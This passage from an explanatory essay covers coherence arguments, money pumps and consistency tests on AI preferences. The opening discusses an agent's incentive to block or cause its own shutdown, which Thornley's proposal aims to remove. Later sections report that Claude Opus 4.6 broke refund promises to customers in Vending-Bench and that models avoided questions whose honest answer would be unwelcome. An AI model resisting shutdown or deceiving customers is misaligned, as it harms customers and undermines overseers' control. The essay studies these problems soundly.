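Complete and transitive preferences make this difficult. Suppose a factory robot prefers making six chairs to making five. If it values five chairs and shutdown equally, it prefers six chairs to shutdown, so it may try to stop people from pressing the button when it expects to make six. If it instead values six chairs and shutdown equally, it prefers shutdown to five chairs, so it may try to get someone to press the button when it expects to make five. A robot that can't rank shutdown against either number of chairs avoids both problems, just as the graduate was unmoved by a small raise.

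In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The robot prefers making six chairs by noon to making five by noon, and twelve by evening to ten by evening. It has no preference between being shut down at noon and in the evening. If it spent some of its wood on a barrier around the button, it would make fewer chairs whether it ran until noon or until evening. The barrier would otherwise change only how likely each shutdown time was.

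Wentworth worried that an agent with no preference might still randomly pick a plan that involves blocking the shutdown button, and then stick to it. Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences aren't enough. The proposal adds requirements for how the agent chooses between uncertain prospects. Incompleteness matters because it allows the agent not to care how likely each shutdown time is.

It is also unclear whether the agent would continue to have options it cannot rank. An agent that prefers X to Y usually has a reason to stop anyone from reversing that preference, because the reversal would lead it to make choices it now considers worse. But if it has no preference between X and Y, acquiring one wouldn't have that effect, so it lacks this reason to resist. Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He has considered training agents to keep their current pattern of preferences as one of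 their goals, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

He would train the agent not to give anything up to change its chances of running for a longer or shorter time. He expects this to be easier to learn than "don't manipulate shutdown", because what counts as manipulation depends on complicated human preferences. He and his collaborators set out to test the idea by training agents in a simple setting, and he has continued to work on it in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He accepts that the method relies partly on agents applying what they learned in training to new situations.

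Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, attribute the incomplete preferences to the human whom the AI system assists. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to pick one may choose differently the next time. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat this change as irrational, and may then have less reason to defer to that person. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to report that they can't compare two answers.

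To make a system accept shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. Their system always puts obeying a shutdown instruction ahead of its other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can make up for disobeying. It can still rank all its options, by comparing them first on whether they obey the instruction and then on how well they accomplish the other tasks.

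## What would push an agent to become unexploitable, and would that protect it?

Step 2 of the argument about resources is that a capable agent does not knowingly give up a useful resource for nothing. Omohundro made this prediction about machines that nobody had built yet. The round-trip theorem shows that an agent with inconsistent prices can lose money, but those prices will become consistent only if something in the agent or its environment changes them.

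In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace suggests three ways an agent could become unexploitable. It might correct itself, its makers might make it more consistent, or more consistent rivals might outperform it. We can test each on her program that arranges gym memberships. The program accepted an upgrade and then a discount, which left its owner paying $6 a week for a worse membership than $5 would have bought. That wastes at least $52 a year.

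### Correction from inside and outside

A companion page from AI Impacts lists what an agent needs before it will correct itself. The agent has to detect the problem, which is hard because neither the upgrade nor the discount looks bad on its own. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve its attention. It also has to conclude that its preferences are at fault, rather than infer that ending up a dollar poorer must be good because it got there by two good exchanges. Finally, it has to be able to change its preferences. Grace adds that she isn't sure a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, but she assumes that it does.

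The owner and the developer can act even if the program doesn't detect the flaw. The owner can complain about the $6 bill, and the developer can make the program compare every new offer with the first one. But they are judging the program by their own preferences rather than the program's. AI Impacts doubts that consistency is a separate motive here, because the owner already has a reason to want a program that shares their preferences. A maker might even benefit from the flaw. If the gym supplied the program for free, for example, the gym would have no reason to fix it.

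Competition could work through a rival program that buys the $5 membership and saves its users $52 a year. This would be slow if few people compared their bills, and might never happen if the wasteful program were much better at finding good gyms. However, Grace notes that competition can probably affect even things that have no preferences, by favouring those that are consistent about the resources they need to survive. This is close to the narrower claim about money and energy. A firm that squanders its cash goes bankrupt whatever its directors want, but it can survive being inconsistent about the colour of its logo.

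Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. They evidently weren't strong enough to make humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, since many people still choose inconsistently in Allais's example. She warns against reading too much into this, because engineers have built computers that quickly did things evolution took far longer to produce. Some other pressure may also have favoured apparent inconsistency in humans, for example if hypocrisy helps social animals. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

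Grace is more confident about the direction of the correction. Suppose an agent will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on how the question comes up. After correcting itself, it will probably value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It probably won't develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins, though that would be just as consistent. It will also get more done, because it will stop working against itself. Grace compares an inconsistent agent to two people who take turns driving a car and want to go to different towns.

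This is also part of her answer to Shah, who showed that any behaviour fits some utility function. Consistency can matter without making any behaviour impossible. If few agents that correct themselves end up twitching on the floor, learning that an agent has corrected itself should make us expect less twitching.

### Training that grades results

Years after Shah published *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky commented beneath it that the essay missed how the argument works in practice. He has in mind AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that go round in circles will score badly and training will remove them. He thinks something similar happened to animals, and that this is why they mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked their desires.

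The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will choose consistently and seek resources. Byrnes accepts that training on results is a good reason to believe the first part, and that developers already train systems this way. But like Shah, he treats the first part as a prediction about developers and their methods, not a consequence of a theorem.

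Another participant replied that people use "coherence arguments" for a family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that Shah's supporters were attacking an artificially narrow version. This dispute is partly about what the term covers. Shah's essay already allows for most of what Yudkowsky says about training. Shah imagines an agent that can predict the world and knows how to change it, but doesn't use any of this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but we know this from facts about builders, not from the agent's intelligence alone.

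Byrnes's premise changes what we should predict, because training only discourages waste that affects the score. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for each parcel, minus one for every minute it takes. A needless six-minute loop lowers its score by six points, so training will tend to remove the loop. But if the robot gets 100 points for any delivery before 5 p.m., and it usually arrives by 2, the loop doesn't lower its score, even though the firm still pays for the electricity. Training would discourage this waste too if the firm subtracted the cost of electricity from the score.

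Even a well-chosen score can only penalise loops that come up in training. If the robot drives in circles only during snowstorms and it trained in summer, its score would never include a penalty for this. Bales similarly concludes, about consistency more generally, that we might expect a trained system to come closest to maximising expected utility in situations like those it trained in.

Training on results also doesn't guarantee that the agent cares about results. A robot that has stopped driving in loops might want to deliver parcels quickly, or it might just have learned to take the shortest road on the map. These two kinds of robot would behave alike until a flood closed that road.

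### What happens to traders who want something else?

Byrnes showed how much depends on his premise with the example of the schoolchildren who trade with pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. The reply was that these children would soon run out of money, and traders who follow consistent procedures would then dominate the market. On this view, a market pushes towards consistency even if no trader wants to be consistent.

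Suppose a girl starts with $1,000. She buys ten shares at $69 because she likes the number, and sells them the next day at $60. She loses $90 each time she does this, so after four rounds she has $640 and can't afford another ten shares. Whoever sold to her at $69 and bought back at $60 has gained $360. If the class includes traders like that, they will have more and more influence on prices.

But the girl hasn't changed her mind about anything. She has paid a total of $360 to see a number she likes on four occasions, and she may think it was worth it. The market has reduced her influence without giving her any reason to want money for its own sake. It would have reduced her influence less if the teacher had topped up everyone's account each morning. Many AI systems are topped up in a similar way, because their owners pay for their electricity and computing time. How much a system's waste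 counts against it then depends on how closely its owner watches the bill.

Markets can also protect inconsistent people from loss, which leaves them with less reason to change. The tenant who prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay up to $25 for each swap, so a single agency that controls all three flats can charge her $75 for going round the circle. If many agencies offer the same swaps, and each swap costs them $1 in paperwork, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $1 and the full circle costs her about $3.

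The same is true if the flats have different market prices. Suppose the right to live in A costs $1,000, C costs $1,050 and B costs $1,100. She pays $50 to move from A to C and another $50 to move from C to B, then gets $100 back when she returns to A. As in the round-trip theorem, the payments cancel because each flat has a single price, even though the tenant has no consistent values of her own.

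David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved a general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets* (2007). The consumers in their model can have very unusual preferences and mistaken beliefs about what they will do later, as long as the value of what they consume in one period doesn't depend on what they consume in others. In a competitive equilibrium, none of these consumers makes a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with.

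The girl in the stock market isn't a counterexample, because a competitive equilibrium requires traders who are too small to move prices, and she trades in order to move them. The protection also has a limit that matters for step 2, because competition removes a dealer's profit but not the real costs of trading. If the fuel and the driver's time for a taxi ride cost $30, the traveller who goes round the cities still spends $900 in a month, however many taxi firms there are.

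### Is full immunity worth its price?

Bales doubts that advanced AI systems will be completely immune to money pumps, though he sees why someone might expect it. Developers will work hard to make systems more capable and will keep the most capable ones. They will probably also use AI to improve AI, for example by generating training data. Bales accepts that if being exploitable makes a system less capable, this work should make systems less exploitable. But he thinks full immunity has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it appears to.

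He starts with organisations that have survived strong competition without becoming immune. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board can have inconsistent preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. For example, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Many boards vote by majority anyway. Bales infers that the risk of exploitation is small in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh it.

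The cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. A chair who wants X can hold a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then a vote between Y and X, which X wins. A chair who wants Y can start with X against Z instead. But the cycle costs the company no money unless it acts on one vote before holding the next, and boards don't usually keep reopening the same decision.

Democracies can behave inconsistently over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. This can waste resources even if nobody sets out to exploit the country. Grace gives a similar example of a company that has three chief executives with different views, and spends one week expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business. Bales's examples show that organisations can survive such waste, but not that the waste is small, since their rivals may be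 just as inconsistent.

Bales also suggests that greater intelligence might make consistency harder. Researchers have found that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options, so its preferences can be inconsistent in more ways. If you distinguish three pizza toppings, only one group of three could form a circle of preferences, but if you distinguish thirty, 4,060 groups could. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, but it is a reason to doubt that making an agent smarter will automatically make it harder to exploit.

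Immunity to a money pump is useful only if the agent would otherwise encounter the pump. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the offers. For example, only someone with access to a rare mineral can profit from an agent's circular preferences about it. An agent can also lose money without an exploiter, as the traveller does by repeatedly calling taxis, but this gives it a reason to fix only the flaws that its surroundings are likely to expose.

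Making an agent immune to exploitation takes effort that its developers could have put into something else. An AI system that manages investments may lose far more by misjudging companies than through any circle in its preferences, so its developers might do better to improve its financial reasoning. Bales notes that with enough effort they might manage both. A system that designs its own successor also faces the problem described earlier, that a consistent successor may pay for things the original doesn't want.

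Computation is another obstacle. Suppose an agent describes each possible situation by ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 situations and about 524,000 pairs to compare. With thirty facts, there are more than a billion situations and about 576 quadrillion pairs. An agent that compared a billion pairs a second would need around 18 years, and each extra fact would quadruple the time.

An agent can't avoid this work by behaving as if it had done the calculation. To always choose exactly as a perfect maximiser would, it would need something that produces the right choice in every case, and that is the problem that is too hard to solve. Bales says the idea isn't hopeless, because the agent can describe the world more coarsely or use a method that gets close to the best choice.

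An agent that only wants to avoid wasting money has an even easier method. It can put a price on each of the thirty facts and add these up to price a whole situation. It then has to choose only thirty numbers, and its prices for whole situations will be consistent. The method ignores how facts interact, such as when a garden is worth more to someone who has a dog, so the agent could make poor purchases. But if it never paid more for a change than its list allowed, nobody could lead it through a series of trades that returned it to its original situation with less money.

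Bales concludes with a weaker prediction, that advanced AI systems will come under pressure to behave more like unexploitable agents, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. A system that negotiates with thousands of customers a day will probably learn not to sell something and then buy it back at a higher price. We have much less reason to expect it to have consistent preferences about minerals it will never own.

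This is enough to support a modest version of step 2. An agent uses money and energy in almost everything it does, so flaws in how it trades them will come up often, and someone is likely to profit from them. We can expect the agent to waste less of these resources where the losses are large and frequent, but there is no guarantee that it will never waste any.

### Gaps that we can't see

Yudkowsky has defended the claim that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", as quoted in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). This claim doesn't require agents to be completely consistent. Shah explains the claim by saying that if humans could notice an inconsistency in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too, so we should expect it to have dealt with any inconsistency we could find. Shah adds that the agent might leave some flaws that aren't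 worth fixing, but we wouldn't be able to notice any that we could exploit.

The claim is about how the agent looks to a particular observer. A beginner watching a grandmaster play chess won't find any mistakes, though another grandmaster might. If you only care whether you can take money from the agent, the mistakes you can't find don't matter to you. They would still matter to a second agent of similar ability, which could find them.

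The reasoning could fail if the agent notices a flaw but can't change it, perhaps because its developers have locked its preferences. It could also fail if the agent faces more people than it can keep up with. Suppose a million people use the agent, and each independently has a one in a million chance of stumbling on a series of requests that makes it lose money. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63 per cent, and that person can tell the others. The agent could be much cleverer than any of its users and still lose money this way until it or its makers noticed.

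Even if Shah is right that we can predict very little about what an agent will do from its apparent consistency, Yudkowsky's claim still suggests that a would-be exploiter shouldn't plan to control a much more capable agent by finding circular preferences.

### What immunity doesn't protect against

In everyday life, people rarely exploit each other with money pumps. Bales points out that fraudsters use false information, investors use superior knowledge, and employers and states use economic power or threats. All of these methods work even on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

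A perfect maximiser can still lose money to someone who knows more than it does. If it thinks a share is equally likely to be worth $20 or nothing, it will pay up to $10. A seller who knows the share is worthless offers it for $9. The maximiser buys, expecting to gain $1 on average, and loses $9. It should have asked why the seller wanted to sell, and better judgement about sellers would have helped it more than any check on its preferences. A fraudster can also forge the company's accounts, so that even a careful buyer has evidence that the share is valuable.

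Threats can work even when the victim understands its situation perfectly. Suppose a criminal threatens to burn down a firm's $100,000 warehouse unless it pays $5,000. If the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the criminal will do it, refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. A maximiser that considers only this choice pays the $5,000. Criminals who know that it reasons this way have a reason to threaten it again.

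Criminals might not threaten a firm known never to pay. Once a threat has arrived, refusing goes against the firm's interests as we have described them, but a reputation for refusing saves it money overall. A far-sighted maximiser would try to build the same reputation, and might succeed if criminals could see that it would keep to its policy. But consistent preferences aren't enough for this, because the maximiser must also plan ahead and convince others.

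Bargaining power doesn't require a threat. Imagine a town with only one employer. A worker's labour is worth $30 an hour to the employer, and she could otherwise earn at most $7 an hour from odd jobs. The employer offers $8. If money is all she cares about, she should accept, because she gains a dollar an hour. We may think the employer is exploiting her, but she hasn't made a mistake, and making her preferences more consistent wouldn't raise her wages.

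None of these agents is exploitable in the sense used here. The share buyer accepted a risk that looked worth taking, the firm kept its warehouse, and the worker earns more than she would have otherwise. So an agent can be safe from money pumps and still lose most of what it has.

Bales uses this to argue that immunity is worth less than it seems, because someone eager to exploit an AI system can use another method. This is true of a determined exploiter, but immunity still helps against a casual one. Money pumps are unusually attractive to casual exploiters because they guarantee a profit, can be legal, and require no lies.

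### Money lost by perfect maximisers

Some cases from decision theory are harder to dismiss because the agent has consistent preferences and nobody deceives it, yet it still ends up worse off than it had to be.

One involves an infinite series of offers. In a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She stays in Eden if she takes only finitely many, but God expels her if she takes infinitely many. To add some numbers, suppose the first slice is worth $1 to her, the second 50 cents, the third 25 cents, and so on, so the whole apple is worth $2. Staying in Eden is worth $1,000.

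Taking any one slice can't change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off taking each slice whatever she does about the others. If she considers each offer separately, she therefore takes every slice and ends up $998 worse off than if she had refused them all. Foresight doesn't help, because if she expects to take all the later slices, she also expects to be expelled anyway and may as well take this one.

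She needs a way to commit to a plan. If she could decide to take ten slices and then stop, she would stay in Eden and have nearly $2 worth of apple. There is no best plan, because taking one more slice would always be slightly better, but almost any plan that stops is far better than taking every slice.

Bales leaves infinite series of decisions out of his argument because real systems make only finitely many. If there were a thousand slices and Eve were expelled only for taking all of them, she would refuse the last one. The puzzle therefore gives little reason to expect real agents to lose money. But it does show that an agent with consistent preferences can choose the better option every time and still follow a dominated strategy.

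The other case, from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, needs only two decisions. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would cause, and treats anything that has already happened as fixed. A seller offers this agent two closed boxes for $1 each, and the agent can buy one or neither. The seller has already predicted what the agent will do, and her predictions are right three times in four. She has put $3 in each box she predicted the agent wouldn't buy, and left any other box empty.

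At least one box contains $3, so the chances that the agent assigns to "money in the left box" and "money in the right box" must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least ½. The agent expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = 50 cents by buying that box, so it buys it. But the seller predicts its purchase correctly three times in four, so the agent finds $3 only one time in four and loses $1 − ¼ × $3 = 25 cents on average.

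The agent sometimes wins, but Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that guarantees a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent knows that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays to cancel. It has now lost 20 cents for certain, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

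The agent wants only money, and its preferences between gambles can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Those axioms concern gambles with given probabilities, so they don't determine which probabilities the agent should use when its choice is evidence about what is in the box. An agent that treats its choice as evidence would expect any box it bought to have a three in four chance of being empty. It would refuse to buy on Tuesday, so it would have no reason to pay on Monday.

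A causal decision theorist can also protect itself if it can choose at random. If it picks a box by tossing a coin, and the seller can't predict the toss, it finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. The seller has to predict the agent's choice, which is difficult with a person but may be easier with a computer program. Bales mentions that an adversary with an AI system's source code might find new ways to exploit it. A seller with a copy of the program could run it on Sunday to see which box it picked.

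## What do tests on people and AI systems show?

Researchers have tested consistency in three ways. Some tests ask an agent which of two things it prefers and check whether its answers form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others record what the agent buys and check whether one set of values fits all the purchases. A third kind gives the agent money, lets other people try to get it, and measures how much the agent keeps. An agent may do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a shopkeeper could rank everything in his shop without contradicting himself and still be talked into selling half of it below cost.

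### What supermarket receipts reveal

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied purchase records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. The economists grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up wouldn't look like inconsistency.

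Their money pump index applies to purchases that contradict each other, such as buying basket A when basket B was cheaper, and B when A was cheaper. The index is the amount a trader could have gained from those purchases, divided by what the household spent on them. A trader could gain $1 on each of the bread and milk shopper's two $5 baskets, so her index is ($1 + $1) ÷ ($5 + $5), or 20 per cent.

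Echenique and colleagues found at least one contradiction in the records of 396 households. Most contradictions were small, with the index typically about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. Only a handful of households had a median above 10 per cent. Older, poorer and less educated households had larger losses.

The 6 per cent is an average over contradictory purchases, not the share of the whole food bill that a trader could have taken. If a household spent $213 in every period and had one contradictory pair with an index of 6 per cent, the trader could have taken about $26 of its $5,538 total food spending, or less than half a per cent. Many households had more than one such pair, but the index doesn't add up the losses across pairs.

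Some of the contradictions may not be real, because the records gave shelf prices and shoppers with coupons paid less. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts could explain the contradictions, and they couldn't rule this out for any of them. Even with errors a fifth of that size, only about 5 per cent of the contradictions were too large to explain. They acknowledge that their test is lenient.

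The study also simulated 494 households that divided their spending among the products at random. Only three or four of them contradicted themselves, far fewer than the real households. Passing this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that somebody has consistent preferences.

Lanier and colleagues measure the total that a trader could take over the whole record. To do this, they find the cheapest way to match the baskets to the days when the trader buys them. This is an optimal transport problem, like matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest delivery cost.

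The total includes losses that the earlier index leaves out. Suppose someone buys three packets of coffee at $2 each one week and one packet at $1 the next. Buying one packet in the first week and three in the second would have cost $5 instead of $7, so the total money pump is $2. The earlier index is zero, because three packets would have cost $3 in the second week and the shopper spent only $1. As with the taxi rides in good and lean months, the total may count a shortage of cash as a mistake.

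Lanier and colleagues prove that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up can eventually make as much per day as one who foresees every price and purchase.

They also show that a shopper with consistent preferences can lose money by acting on old prices. The bread and milk shopper bought more of whichever was more expensive that day. If she had mixed up the two days' prices, she was trying to buy more of whichever was cheaper. In that case her preferences may be fine, but she needs to check the price labels.

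### Asking language models what they prefer

The best-known test of consistency in AI systems is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told each model to choose one by replying "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders, and for most experiments they asked each question ten times.

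They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

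To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how likely a model's preferences were to form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The probability would be 25 per cent for a model that chose at random, and it was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their answers more accurately.

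The test of expected utility used gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, the gamble should have a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular candidates.

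Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental preferences in AI models. In each of 20 small scenarios, two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending, with stated probabilities. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting situation according to the endings it was likely to lead to. But the match was poor when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when working hard made promotion less likely. Mazeika and colleagues take the results as further evidence that models value some things as means to an end. The models could also have relied on how such situations usually turn out and ignored the stated probabilities.

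All these results are about models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Does the wording or the order matter?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and a smaller version gave the same ranking when the question changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated the question into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, relabelled the options and put it after long software logs. The rankings remained strongly correlated.

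The order of the options had more effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model picks the first option when it is indifferent. They therefore count such pairs as ties, which makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers.

But a model that couldn't rank the money against the car might also pick the first option, so forcing it to choose and treating decisiveness as a sign of completeness doesn't distinguish the two cases. Raising the sum to $3,100 would help, as the small bonus did with the graduate's two jobs.

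Averaging over the two orders also hides the effect of order, which an exploiter could use. Suppose a model choosing between a car and a sum of money picked whichever was listed first for every sum between $2,000 and $4,000, and traded the way it answered. A dealer could offer it the car for $4,000, listing the car first, and then offer it $2,000 for the car, listing the money first. The model would accept both offers and lose $2,000. Answers that balance out on average wouldn't protect it, because the dealer chooses the order.

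*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models ranked options consistently but were sensitive to how the options were presented. Transitivity scores ran from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Yet adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed how often models chose between those two, as the medium popcorn did for the cinema-goer. The effect was smallest for Gemma 4. Among the open-weight models tested (those whose parameters anyone can download), Gemma 4 was also the only one that didn't favour the first option listed.

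Tests with budgets are older and fewer. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide a series of budgets between two goods at different prices. Its choices fitted a utility function better than human subjects' choices did, but the fit worsened when the researchers described the prices differently.

### One noisy ranking, or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Mazeika and colleagues are wrong to treat the remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. They tested seven open-weight models on 50 items in each of four areas. Two areas called for judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two covered factual questions about which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

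Suppose a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item. If it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed.

Choices that break the rule don't by themselves refute the *Utility Engineering* approach, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A always has a utility of 2, B always has 1, and C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Then A always beats B, and B beats C 54 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 58 per cent of the time. The rule requires 100 per cent, so these choices break it, even though the average utilities rank A above B and B above C.

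Circular preferences are harder to explain with either model, because in both the outcome with the higher average utility is chosen at least half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A language model may contain several consistent rankings, perhaps because it learned from many people with different values, and each answer may draw on one of them. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, describing the answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, between two and three for human respondents, and only one for Gemma 4 31B. The highest counts are the least certain because the method became less accurate on artificial data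 with five rankings.

This resembles the company board whose three directors each have consistent preferences but whose majority votes form a cycle. Suppose a model consulted one director at random before each trade. It would accept each swap in the cycle two times in three, so it would accept all three swaps 8 times in 27, or about 30 per cent. An exploiter would often succeed within a few attempts, unless the model remembered what it had already traded.

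However, the method also found several rankings on the factual questions. Nearly five were needed to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of US cities. That inconsistency presumably comes at least partly from shaky knowledge, rather than from conflicting preferences about city size. Shaky knowledge may also explain some of the inconsistency in the moral answers. In addition, all seven models were fairly small.

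### When models have to do what they choose

A model that gives consistent answers about kayaks and poverty might not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, though they still often named something else. The test also covered only the models' answers, not their actions.

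Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In each trial, a model chose one of two questions to answer or jobs to do, and then started on it. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and made fewer circular choices. Several models strongly favoured one position on the list, so Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically before scoring the tasks.

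The choices also showed preferences that the models might not have reported. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and nearly all preferred questions based on what they write when they are free to write anything.

In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For the same amount of text, they were more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks, like putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, like writing metaphors. If their choices depended only on the amount of text, the kind of task wouldn't matter. So we can't use the amount of text to measure what a model gives up, as we have used money, unless we also know how strongly the model tends to avoid that kind of task.

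The experiment also gave the models nothing to save or spend, and a model can rank tasks with perfect consistency but still manage a budget very badly.

### Giving a model a shop to run

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. The shop started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

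Anthropic's account of the trial describes several kinds of mistake:

- The model bought a batch of metal cubes, which staff had asked for as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without checking the cost, so this was poor bookkeeping.
- For a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. This too was a failure to keep track of the facts.
- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said only that it would bear the request in mind. It lost nothing it already had, but it missed an easy gain.
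- Staff talked it into discount codes and free items. This was persuasion.

The model's handling of discounts comes closest to showing inconsistent preferences. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Its policy may have depended on who had spoken to it last, or it may have lost track of its decision.

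Anthropic suspected that the model gave in so easily because its training had made it eager to help. If it wanted to please customers for their own sake, it got something it wanted for its money, like the donor who gives to a hospital. The shop's owners would still have reason to complain, since they had asked for a profit.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. But the same model did badly in some runs, typically because it assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and never recovered. In one run it decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime. Bad record-keeping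 explains these losses, so there is no need to assume that the model had circular preferences.

A harder version followed in November 2025, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year, while GPT-5.1 reached about $1,500. Andon Labs thought GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, and in one case it paid a supplier that had closed. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, partly by promising customers refunds and then not paying them. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result shows how well it pursued an assigned goal. We can't infer that it would seek money without such instructions.

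Later models also did better in the real shop. By December 2025, Anthropic had moved the shop to newer versions of Claude with better tools for tracking costs, and it rarely had a week with a loss. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom that month, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, partly by using forged company documents, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

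Nobody in these cases took the model's money by leading it round a circle of trades. Better records and more suspicion would have prevented most of the losses, while consistent preferences alone would have prevented few. To test for a money pump directly, a customer could offer the shop a series of swaps between crisps, nuts and chocolate, charging a little each time and varying the order and wording of the offers. If the shop ended up with its original stock and less cash, despite accurate records and an honest customer, that would be much better evidence of inconsistent preferences than a month of bad sales.
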